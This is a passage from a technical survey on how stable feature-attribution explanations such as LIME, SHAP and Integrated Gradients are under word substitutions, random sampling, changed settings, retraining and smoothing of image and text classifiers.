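A new method by Yin and colleagues takes several small gradient steps instead of one. It did slightly better than gradient saliency on BERT and matched or slightly beat it on the BiLSTM.

In the last row, the correlation between two sets of random scores falls as low as −0.39, when it should be about 0, because the search can choose the most different of many draws. LIME also draws new masks each time, so part of its poor result must come from the same effect. Its correlation of 0.00 on Yelp reviews is only 0.25 above that of random scores. LIME is therefore a bad choice for anyone who runs it once with these settings, but the results don't show that substitutions change the ranking it would converge to with enough masks.

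Occlusion, which replaces one word at a time with a reference value, shows how removing words affects stability more clearly than LIME does, because it has no random step. It is less stable than gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients on BERT, but close to Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM. A method that scores words by removing them can therefore be much more stable than LIME appears here.

Using gradients does not make a method stable either. Gradient times input uses the same derivatives as gradient saliency but multiplies each one by the word's embedding, so a word's score can change sign and the word can move from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Gradient saliency has no negative scores. This difference may explain why the correlation for gradient times input on BERT is less than half that of gradient saliency in two of the three collections.

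Sinha and colleagues found LIME and Integrated Gradients much closer in stability. The correlations below come from texts where the search changed at most 10% of the words. The third classifier is a BERT model trained to resist misleading substitutions.

| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, film reviews | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| LIME, film reviews | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
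| Integrated Gradients, news | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| LIME, news | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The two methods are about equally stable on film reviews. On news, which one is more stable depends on the classifier. LIME might have done better with more masks. Sinha and colleagues used only 500, which Burger and colleagues criticise as far too few. The gap could also be smaller because the search selected texts by the distance between the scores and not by rank, so it had less opportunity to exploit random changes in LIME's ranking. Sinha and colleagues also counted negative correlations as zero, which raises the average of any method whose ranking sometimes reverses.

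Researchers have also tested a third kind of score, *attention*, in this way. A transformer computes weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, and some users read these weights as importance scores. Ivankay and colleagues compared attention with gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients on six classifiers and five text datasets. The attention weights of transformers seemed more robust than the other attributions, although the search could change the scores from every method. In BERT, the weights in later layers were less robust than those in earlier ones. This may be because some early weights depend mainly on a word's position. For example, weights that always point to the next word would stay the same after any substitution but explain very little about the prediction.

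None of the three comparisons includes SHAP, so they can't show whether it has the same problems as LIME. Still, at least when the classifier is BERT, they show clearer differences between the methods than the stability rates on RoBERTa did.

### Newer language models

More recent work tests newer models, but mostly to present a new method. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses Phi-3, a language model that generates text. It adds noise to the token embeddings and measures how much each token's score varies, and it compares attributions for active and passive versions of a sentence. HETA does better than the older methods on both tests. Like maximum sensitivity on images, the noise test favours methods with smaller scores unless all the scores are on the same scale.

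*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tests SHAP on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using paraphrases instead of single substitutions. Its stability score for BERT on film reviews fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing, and the scores for the other two models also fell. Because the paper tests only one attribution method, it doesn't show whether SHAP is more or less stable than the alternatives. How the methods rank in stability on current language models is therefore largely unknown.

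### How the similarity measure changes the verdict

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, repeated the search on LIME with nine similarity measures. An attempt succeeded if it found an altered text whose ranking was no more than a given percentage similar to the original. The classifier was DistilBERT. These are the success rates at a threshold of 50%:

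| Measure | Tweets | Symptoms | Symptoms, with credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 29% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Jaccard, weighted by score | 0% | 2% | not tested |

LIME seems extremely fragile on symptom descriptions from the Jaccard row alone, but very robust from the weighted version alone. This is partly because "50% similar" means something different on each scale. For example, if two six-word lists agree on the first four words and differ on the last two, their Jaccard similarity is 4/8, which already counts as a success. Their RBO at $p = 0.5$, rescaled so that identical lists score 1, is 0.99.

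The formula that Burger and colleagues print for Kendall's tau is a more likely cause of their result than the measure's sensitivity to LIME's noise, which is their explanation. Kendall's tau normally depends on how many pairs of words change their relative order, while their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the last of ten words moves to the top, all ten positions differ, so their formula gives a similarity of 0. Only 9 of the 45 pairs have changed order, so the usual tau is 0.6. Their finding that the measure is useless for this purpose probably applies only to the printed version.

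The last column of the table shows results when a replacement gets partial credit for being close in meaning to the original word. In one example, "puked" replaces "vomit" and stays in third place. An ordinary overlap measure counts this as one word lost and another gained, although a user would hardly notice the difference. With partial credit, the success rate for Jaccard falls from 98% to 8%, so most of the instability Jaccard had measured came from the substitutes. The rate for RBO at $p = 0.5$ doesn't change.

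However, the drop for Jaccard is probably too large, because Burger and colleagues applied the new measures to altered texts that the search had found using the old ones. A search that aimed to lower the new measure might well succeed more often. Their measure of synonymity also uses word embeddings, which tend to rate even unrelated words as somewhat similar.

### Should a new word change the explanation?

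An attribution often should change when the words of a text change. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, replacing "a sometimes tedious film" with "a occasionally exasperating flick" leaves the label "negative" but lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.98 to 0.57, which justifies a change in the attribution. On average, four substitutions lowered DistilBERT's confidence on such reviews from 0.97 to 0.82. RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98, but its attributions changed too, so falling confidence can't fully explain the changes.

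A substitution can also change what the features are. LIME for text usually removes every occurrence of a word at once. In a tweet that Burger and colleagues took from a hate-speech collection, the search replaced "think" with "thinking", which the tweet already contained, and "thinking" rose from fifth to first place. Its new score measures the effect of removing two words instead of one, so a higher rank is not surprising.

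The studies use several controls to separate such justified changes from instability. The limit on the classifier's score in the test by Yin and colleagues rules out cases like the "exasperating flick" if the limit is tight. Leaving the top-ranked words in place, as in the "joint" example, ensures that their ranks don't fall just because other words have replaced them. A comparison with unaltered text shows how much of the change is noise.

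None of these controls can show that the classifier used the remaining words in the same way, since it might give the same score for different reasons. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation could come from the model or from the attribution method. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains variation in its own method's results as real changes in how the parts of a prompt depend on each other. That may be true, but one could defend any unstable method in the same way, so the claim needs evidence that doesn't come from the attributions.

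In experiments by Ivankay and colleagues, substitutions found for one classifier and method also disturbed the attributions of other classifiers and methods. They did so more than random substitutions, in some cases by about 0.4 in correlation. Random noise in a single method would not carry over like this. The evidence is limited and indirect, but some of the substitutions probably change how classifiers process a text, which would not be surprising when "cinematographic" replaces "movie".

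## How much does an explanation change between runs and settings?

Two runs of sampled SHAP on the same restaurant review, with 200 masks each, share only about one of their five highest-ranked words. LIME can be just as inconsistent on photographs, depending on how it weights its masks. Using more masks makes the results more consistent, but thousands may be needed. Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients give the same scores on every run, but changing a setting such as the baseline can still change which feature ranks first.

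### Why close scores swap places

In the simplest form of sampled SHAP, a feature's score is an average over $n$ random draws. If each draw has a standard deviation of $s$, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Suppose the explanation of the turtle photograph keeps three patches. The front flipper ranks third with a true score of 0.50, and the rear flipper ranks fourth with 0.45. Single draws have a standard deviation of 0.5.

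| Draws per patch | Standard error of the difference | One run puts the rear flipper ahead | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.141 | 36% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,600 | 0.018 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The head, with a score of 0.90, is very unlikely to drop out. Swaps are more common when there are more features because the scores are closer together. If the scores of 196 patches were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores would be about 0.005 apart, and even 1,600 draws would leave an error more than three times that size. Several patches around 49th place would then move in or out of the explanation between runs, though most of the top 49 would stay.

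LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate all the scores together in one regression, which can't separate the effects of more features than it has masks. With 25 masks and a 100-token review, many different sets of scores fit the data equally well.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP with five random seeds on BERT classifiers. They used 500 Yelp reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

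| Masks | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: top-5 tokens shared | Sentence pairs: rank correlation | Sentence pairs: top-5 tokens shared | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 123 |

Even with 8,000 masks, two runs typically differ in about one of the top five tokens. Explanations were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can decide a label, so a sample that misses the right combination gives a very different estimate. They also found that runs with similar scores can rank tokens very differently. With 25 masks, the mean squared difference between runs on the reviews rounded to 0.00, but the rankings were almost unrelated.

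Revealing the words one by one in 25 random orders worked better than Kernel SHAP with 25 masks, giving a rank correlation of 0.84 on the reviews and 3.4 shared tokens. But each order needs a classifier run for every word, so this took 184 seconds per review. To save time, Yang and colleagues trained a second model that predicts the Shapley values directly in under 50 milliseconds. Once trained, this model has no random step, so it repeats the same explanation, including any errors, each time it runs on the same input.

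### Masks with almost no weight

Tan, Tian and Li (*GLIME*, 2023) trace much of LIME's instability on images to the extra weight it gives to nearly intact inputs. With Euclidean distance, a mask that removes $m$ superpixels has weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$. At LIME's default kernel width for images, $\sigma = 0.25$, each removed superpixel divides the weight by about nine million.

In an image with 20 superpixels, a typical random mask removes ten and gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only one mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two, so a sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing no such mask. LIME's regression also penalizes large coefficients, and with such tiny weights the penalty affects the fit more than the data does. The scores shrink towards zero, and the ranking depends on whichever masks in the sample removed the fewest superpixels.

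Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed. At the default width, the top-20 Jaccard overlap between runs was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. In an image with 40 superpixels, two random selections of 20 would share ten on average. Dropping the weights made LIME more stable at this width, which supports Tan and colleagues' diagnosis.

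Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel independently with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and then counts every mask equally. With infinitely many masks, it would give the same scores as LIME. In practice, Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 masks at the default width, and an overlap of 0.998 from 1,024.

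This result is probably less impressive than it looks. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula removes any given superpixel about once in nine million masks, so a sample of 1,024 masks would almost certainly consist of identical copies of the complete photograph, which contain no information about individual superpixels. The regression would give them all the same score, and the software could break the ties the same way on every run. The bound that Tan and colleagues give for GLIME-Binomial contains the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at this width, so it does not guarantee that 400 masks are enough. The code may use milder weights than the formula, since the overlap with 128 masks was 0.952 rather than exactly 1. At the three wider kernels they tested, where masks do remove superpixels, the overlap with 1,024 masks was between 0.66 and 0.77. Tan and colleagues still found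 GLIME-Binomial more stable than LIME at these widths and on film reviews.

Tiny weights can't fully explain LIME's instability, because they depend on the choice of distance. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, the default in the LIME software, a mask that keeps half the superpixels gets a weight of about 0.25 at the same kernel width. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (*SAM*, 2020) used LIME's default settings except for the ones they were testing and still found large differences between seeds. On 1,735 ImageNet photographs, the average structural similarity between LIME maps was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet50.

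### Dropping superpixels that change sign

A superpixel can support the prediction in one run of LIME and count against it in the next. SLICE, a method by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, looks for such superpixels and removes them from the explanation. It resamples one set of masks 10,000 times and fits a regression to each resample. If a superpixel's coefficient is positive with probability $p_+$ and negative with probability $p_-$, its *sign entropy* is

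$$H = -p_+ \log_2 p_+ - p_- \log_2 p_-$$

The entropy of a superpixel's sign is 0 if the sign never changes, 0.47 if it is positive 90% of the time, and 1 if both signs are equally likely. SLICE drops every superpixel with an entropy above 0 and repeats the procedure on the rest. It also blurs superpixels instead of blacking them out, and for each image it uses the amount of blur at which a linear model best fits the classifier's outputs.

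Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 pet photographs and 50 everyday scenes, with two classifiers and 20 runs per image. They scored each method by multiplying one minus the average sign entropy by the average rank-biased overlap, and SLICE scored significantly higher than LIME. This measure favours SLICE because SLICE selects superpixels for low sign entropy. They also set the overlap's parameter to 0.2, which puts 80% of the weight on the top-ranked superpixel.

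Most of the gain seems to come from the blur. Blurring alone scored almost as high as the full method, while dropping superpixels without blurring scored lower. The blur reaches only two pixels in each direction, so a blurred superpixel is still easy to recognise. The classifier's output therefore varies less between masks, but the scores measure how it reacts to slight blurring rather than to missing parts of the image.

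Bora and colleagues also removed superpixels in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, where a smaller area is better. SLICE beat LIME on 44 to 49 of the 50 images in each combination of dataset and classifier, but the median advantage was only 0.005 to 0.010. SLICE took 89 seconds per image on Inception v3, compared with 19 for LIME. In 89 seconds, LIME could use over four times as many masks, which would roughly halve its sampling error. A comparison at equal running time would be more informative, as would one with GLIME, which Bora and colleagues did not test.

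### Sampling until the ranking is settled

One can keep sampling until the top of the ranking is clear, rather than fix the number of samples in advance. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, start with a test for finished scores. It checks whether the highest-ranked feature leads every other feature by more than sampling error would explain. If so, it moves on to second place, and it stops at the first unclear lead. On German credit data with 20 features, at a permitted error rate of 5%, this test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

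When two features are too close to call, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate how many samples per feature would separate them:

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2)$$

Here $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two scores, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single draws, $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. For the two flippers, with $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives $(1.645/0.05)^2 \times 0.5$, or 542 draws each. If the gap were 0.005, each would need about 54,000 draws. Each draw runs the classifier twice, with and without the patch, so that pair would take over 200,000 runs. If the scores are exactly tied, no number of draws can separate them.

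Even 542 draws would settle the order of the flippers only about half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Adding draws and retesting until the result is significant would break the guarantee, since every extra test is another chance for a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two methods that avoid this problem. StableSHAP discards the draws for the two unclear features and takes a new sample for each. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its draws but uses a stricter test that remains valid however often it is run.

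StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP were each run 50 times on 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. StableSHAP's highest error rate on any input equalled the permitted rate, whether that was 10% or 20%. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but usually failed to settle the order of the top five features within its budget. A version for LIME also stayed within the permitted error rates, though on two of the datasets it did not settle the top five for every input.

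The guarantee means that the reported top features are probably the ones unlimited sampling would give with the same settings. Changing the settings could change the top features, even with unlimited sampling.

### Settings that change the ranking

Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients can reverse the ranking of features. For a linear classifier, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. Suppose the classifier's score is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and an image has brightness values $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.7$. With a black baseline of 0, the attributions are 1.8 and 2.1, so $x_2$ ranks first, but with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 they are 0.8 and 0.6, and $x_1$ ranks first.

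The number of steps can also change how features rank. Suppose one feature contributes 0.9 linearly, and another contributes 1 but stops having an effect halfway along the path. A sum over five evenly spaced points gives the second feature 0.8 and ranks it lower, while 25 points give it 0.96 and rank it higher. Rerunning the method with five points repeats the mistake, but the completeness check reveals it because the scores add up to 1.7 instead of 1.9. There is no such check for the choice between adding signed pixel scores and adding their absolute values within a patch.

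These examples show that the order can change, but they don't measure how often it does on real photographs. Bansal and colleagues' tests don't measure this either, because they held the number of steps for Integrated Gradients at 100. But they varied the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages from 50 to 800, and the maps had an average structural similarity of 0.64 on GoogLeNet and 0.79 on ResNet50. For occlusion, they changed the width of the covering patch from 29 pixels to values between 5 and 53, and the average similarities on the same two networks were 0.62 and 0.82. In one constructed image, covering small parts of a large tennis ball barely changed the classifier's output, so the smaller patches produced a blank map.

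For LIME, the number of superpixels seems to matter more than the random seed. Bansal and colleagues scored explanations by adding superpixels in order of importance and tracking the rise in predicted probability. Changing the number of superpixels moved the average score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. That ratio exaggerates the difference for a single explanation, because Bansal and colleagues first averaged the scores over 1,735 images. Averaging shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 42 but does not shrink a shift common to all images. If the number of superpixels shifted every image's score equally, the ratio for one image would be about 3.

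The kernel width changes what LIME measures, even with unlimited masks. Suppose a classifier gives "turtle" a score of 0.8 if either the head or the shell is visible, and adds 0.1 if the flipper is visible. With a very narrow kernel, LIME in effect removes one superpixel at a time. Hiding only the head or only the shell doesn't change the classifier's score, so both get an attribution of 0, and the flipper ranks first with 0.1. With a very wide kernel, all masks count equally. The head then adds 0.8 only in the half of the masks that hide the shell, so its attribution is 0.4. The shell gets 0.4 for the same reason, and the flipper ranks last with 0.1.

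The colour that replaces missing superpixels also affects the explanation. Tan and colleagues compared black, white, red, blue and yellow with the superpixel's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 masks, explanations with different replacement colours agreed on the top superpixel less than 70% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably sampling error.

### Retraining the model

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) shows that explanations of text classifiers that differ only in their initial weights can rank tokens differently, even when the classifiers agree on the vast majority of predictions. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) repeats this kind of test with ten BERT models and measures the Jaccard overlap of the top-ranked quarter of tokens. Rankings from ALTI, a method that traces how tokens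 mix inside the model, overlapped more across the ten models than rankings from gradient-based methods did.

Any such overlap needs a baseline, since two random selections of a quarter of the tokens have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14. *More Than Words* (2021) compares a trained BERT model with an untrained one on film reviews. The top quarters of tokens ranked by SHAP had at least one token in common in 92% of cases, so sharing a few top tokens is no evidence that two models learned the same thing. In the same paper, scoring whole sentences often made explanations agree better between retrained models, though not on every dataset.

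For image classifiers, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as known that attribution maps vary between training seeds. Its method correlates the rankings that differently trained models give to the regions of an image, and these correlations stayed stable across seeds for ResNet50 and Inception v3. However, a stable correlation over many images does not show how many top-ranked patches two retrained networks share on a single image.

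*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) gives the clearest number, though for tabular data. On the German credit data, the top features of retrained networks shared just over one attribute on average. Combining several networks into an ensemble made saliency maps agree more, and larger ensembles increased the agreement further. But the resulting map explains the ensemble's prediction, so it helps only if the ensemble is the model in use.

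## Is the instability in the explanation or in the model?

Usually both contribute. If a classifier's output or slope changes abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, an accurate attribution must also change, whichever method computes it. Masking adds another problem, because a classifier may react to the blank patches instead of the rest of the picture. Smoothing the model's predictions or training it differently can make explanations much steadier. Some of these changes make the classifier less accurate, and the explanation then describes the altered model instead of the original.

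### Why curvature makes gradients swing

Gradient saliency measures the slope of the output, which can change sharply even when the output barely changes. For example, the graph of the one-variable model $f(x) = x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ is nearly a straight line, but its derivative, $1 + 2\cos(100x)$, swings between 3 and −1. Moving $x$ from 0.628 to 0.660 raises the output by only 0.03, while the derivative drops from 3 to −1. Gradient saliency is correct at both points, because the model's slope really does change that much.

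For a model with many inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix $H$, the Hessian. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

so the gradient of a sharply curved model can turn a long way in a short distance. In a network built from ReLUs, the raw class score consists of many linear pieces. Its gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the border to the next one.

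A method that removes features compares outputs instead of slopes. With a baseline of 0, the removal score of $x$ in the example is $f(x) - f(0)$, which rises from 0.63 to 0.66 over the same interval. The ripple can change this score by at most 0.02. Integrated Gradients gives the same score here because of completeness. With several features, however, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so curvature can still shift attribution from one feature to another.

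### A bound for methods that remove features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general version of this. Their main assumption is that the model $f$ is *Lipschitz continuous* with some constant $L$, which means that moving the input by a distance $D$ never changes the output by more than $LD$. If fixed values replace the removed features, the same limit holds for masked inputs, because masking two images in the same way can't push them further apart. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two masked outputs. Each output moves by at most $LD$, so the Shapley value moves by at most $2LD$. Combining all $d$ features gives

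$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \|x - x'\|_2$$

where $\phi(f,x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$. The same bound holds for occlusion and for the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. The theorem lists no factor for LIME, because LIME's scores depend on its kernel, penalty and intercept, although occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values are all special cases of it.

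If the method fills the gaps with realistic values that fit the visible features, $L + 2BM$ replaces $L$ in the bound. $B$ is a limit on the size of the output, and $M$ measures how quickly the plausible fillings change when the visible features do. Lin and colleagues have to assume that such an $M$ exists, and it may be very large if some features nearly determine others, as neighbouring patches of a photograph often do.

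For a similar guarantee, gradient-based methods need the gradient itself to be Lipschitz continuous, which is a stronger condition. In the ripple example, the Lipschitz constant is 3 for the output and 200 for the derivative.

The bound is usually much too loose to certify an explanation. If $L = 0.1$ and a brightened photograph is at distance 2 from the original, each patch's Shapley value could change by 0.4. But when 196 patches share a total score of at most 1, the average score is at most about 0.005. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative because they must hold for every input and every size of change.

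Their intermediate results do allow a much tighter bound for the Banzhaf value. They show that its scores, taken together, move by at most $2^{1-d/2}$ times the combined movement of all $2^d$ masked outputs. If each output moves by at most $LD$, their combined Euclidean movement is at most $2^{d/2}LD$, and multiplying the two gives

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

The limit no longer includes the factor $\sqrt{d}$, so it is 14 times lower for 196 patches. Occlusion can't achieve this reduction because it uses only $d+1$ outputs, and an unusual output for the full image affects every score.

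The bounds are consistent with LIME and Kernel SHAP coming last when Klein and colleagues altered images. They assume that the method uses every mask, so they don't cover the sampling noise in LIME and Kernel SHAP. That noise doesn't come from the model's curvature or its Lipschitz constant. The bounds also limit distances between scores, not changes in rank.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of these attributions depends largely on the robustness of the model. They tested this by training networks on wine-quality data and handwritten digits with increasing *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. More weight decay made Shapley values move less when the input changed, because a network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed the product of its layers' norms. Halving every norm in a three-layer network lowers that limit by a factor of eight. The penalty also limits curvature, so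 it helps gradient-based methods too. However, some of the improvement may only reflect scale, because a network with a flatter output also has smaller Shapley values.

### Half-blank images

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound for changes to the model. If two models differ by at most $\eta$ on every possible input, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\eta$. These inputs include photographs with black squares in them, so two classifiers could agree on every real photograph but get very different SHAP explanations because they disagree on half-blank ones. When the method fills the removed regions with realistic content, the models only need to agree on realistic inputs for the bound to hold.

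Half-blank images are unlike ordinary training data, which distorts the classifier's predictions. Researchers call this *missingness bias*. It affects the scores that LIME and SHAP compute, and it also affects the stability rate when the test masks everything outside the explanation. In the turtle example, the three added patches might contain good evidence for a coral reef, or the 144 patches that are still black might have brought the classifier so close to "coral reef" that almost any addition would have changed the label. One way to find out is to fill the hidden patches with blurred content or an average colour and see whether the same three patches still change the label.

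The shape of an explanation matters too. A compact block of 7 by 7 patches in the middle of an image has 28 borders between a visible patch and a blank one, while 49 patches scattered at random have about 137. These borders are sharp artificial edges, and convolutional networks respond strongly to edges. The random baseline in the comparison by Jin and colleagues may have done badly partly because of its shape. Methods that select connected regions may likewise have an advantage that has little to do with finding the right evidence.

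Vision Transformers are probably less affected by this than ResNets. A ResNet slides small filters across the whole picture, so a blank patch changes the filter responses along the edges of the visible patches next to it. A Vision Transformer first encodes each patch separately. If the mask follows the same grid, blank patches don't change the encodings of visible ones, although they can still influence later layers.

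The evidence fits this but is indirect. When Xue and colleagues hid random patches and averaged the predictions, ResNet50 lost more accuracy than either of the two transformers, ViT and RoBERTa. They suspect that the transformer architecture copes better with missing features. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern but attribute it to the random masking in transformer training, and neither test separates the effect of architecture from that of training.

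A lower stability rate on ResNet50 than on ViT is therefore weak evidence that explanations of ResNet50 are worse. Comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients on one network is safer, since both explanations leave 147 patches blank. Testing the same selected patches on both networks could separate the two causes. If patches with high stability rates on ViT have low rates on ResNet50, whichever method chose them, ResNet50's response to blank patches is the likelier cause.

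Fine-tuning on masked inputs is a more direct remedy. Xue and colleagues did this for five epochs, using two masked versions of every training input. They say they set a share $\lambda$ of the features to zero in one version and $\lambda/2$ in the other, but $\lambda$ is the share that smoothing keeps. This is probably a slip, because setting only $\lambda/2$ to zero would leave more features visible in the second version. They say that version prepares the classifier for the smoothing mask and the explanation's mask together, which leave fewer visible. Jin and colleagues describe no such fine-tuning for their image models, so missingness bias may affect their stability rates more.

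### Smoothing by random masking

Xue and colleagues call their way of smoothing a classifier $f$ *multiplicative smoothing* (MuS). It averages the predictions over masked copies of the input, with random masks $z$ that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$:

$$M_\lambda f(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x \odot z)\big], \qquad \Pr(z_i = 1) = \lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 0$ every input gets the same prediction.

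Smoothing makes it possible to guarantee hard stability without checking every addition. Adding one patch to an explanation changes only the share $\lambda$ of copies that keep the patch. Even if the prediction changes completely in all of those copies, the average probability of any class moves by at most $\lambda$. After $r$ additions, the leading class can have lost at most $\lambda r$, and the runner-up can have gained at most $\lambda r$. The leading class therefore stays the same as long as $2\lambda r$ does not exceed its lead over the runner-up, $p_A - p_B$, which gives the radius $r = (p_A - p_B)/(2\lambda)$ mentioned earlier.

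If the smoothed classifier gives "loggerhead sea turtle" 0.80 and "coral reef" 0.10 at $\lambda = 0.25$, the radius is $0.70/0.5 = 1.4$. Adding any one patch can't change the prediction, because it leaves "turtle" with at least 0.55 and "reef" with at most 0.35. Two patches could in principle reverse the order, with "turtle" at 0.30 and "reef" at 0.60.

The lead $p_A - p_B$ can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, however good the explanation is:

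| Keep probability $\lambda$ | Largest possible radius | Whole patches guaranteed with a lead of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

A radius of 2 at $\lambda = 0.25$ requires the classifier to be completely certain on every copy. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches, so an explanation that keeps the top quarter has 16 patches, and the average copy shows four of those. Very few classifiers will be completely certain from four patches. Lowering $\lambda$ raises the maximum radius but leaves even less of the image visible, which tends to reduce the lead.

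Xue and colleagues compute the average exactly, without running the classifier on all $2^{64}$ possible masks, by linking the random choices of which features to keep. Each feature has a fixed position on a circle, and after a random rotation the method keeps the features that land in an arc covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle. There are 64 possible rotations, so running the classifier once for each gives the exact average. The guarantee still holds because the argument above uses only the probability of keeping each feature and doesn't assume that the choices are independent.

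To test how cautious the certificate is, Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, using SHAP explanations on ViT and 250 images. The search often found none until it had added as much as half of the input. A failed search doesn't prove that the explanation for a particular image is stable, but half the image is so much more than the one or two patches certified that the certificate clearly misses most of the stability that exists.

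Jin and colleagues' sampled estimates give useful guarantees at radii far beyond $1/(2\lambda)$ and don't need smoothing, but unlike the MuS certificates, they don't cover every addition. On RoBERTa, the MuS certificates can be competitive at small radii, but only with very strong smoothing ($\lambda = 1/8$).

### Does mild smoothing make explanations more stable?

Jin and colleagues also tried smoothing that was too mild to give a useful certificate, keeping each feature with probability 0.5 or more. They used 200 images and 200 tweets, averaged the predictions over 32 random masks, and selected a random quarter of the features as the explanation. Stability rates generally rose, more at small radii than at large ones. The effect was clearest for ResNet50 and ResNet18, smaller for RoBERTa and smallest for ViT.

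Mild smoothing reportedly reduces accuracy only slightly, but heavier smoothing, such as a keep probability of 0.25, reduces it significantly. Accuracy fell more gradually for the transformers than for the ResNets, so the ResNets gained the most stability but also lost the most accuracy. Stability rates for smoothed models should be reported with accuracy, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has a perfect stability rate. The use of random selections is another limitation, since explanations from LIME or SHAP might gain less from smoothing if they are already more stable.

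To explain the gain, Jin and colleagues split the classifier's output into contributions from sets of features. For a mask $\alpha$, the output is

$$h(\alpha) = \sum_{T \subseteq \alpha} \tilde h(T)$$

where the weight $\tilde h(T)$ counts only if every feature in the set $T$ is visible. They call this the *monotone basis*. Suppose the turtle's head contributes 0.3 on its own, the shell contributes 0.2, and the two together contribute a further 0.4. The output is then 0.9 when both are visible. In a smoothed classifier, all the features in $T$ stay visible with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, so smoothing multiplies the weight by that amount. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three weights become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, and the output falls to 0.35.

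Let $\gamma$ be the margin, meaning how far the output can move before the label changes, and let $Q$ be an upper limit on its average movement when someone adds up to $r$ features. At most a share $Q/\gamma$ of the additions can then move the output by more than $\gamma$, because otherwise the average movement would exceed $Q$. Smoothing shrinks every weight that contributes to $Q$ by a factor of $\lambda$ or more. The theorem follows:

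$$\tau_r(h,\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{Q}{\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau_r(M_\lambda h,\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{\lambda Q}{\gamma}$$

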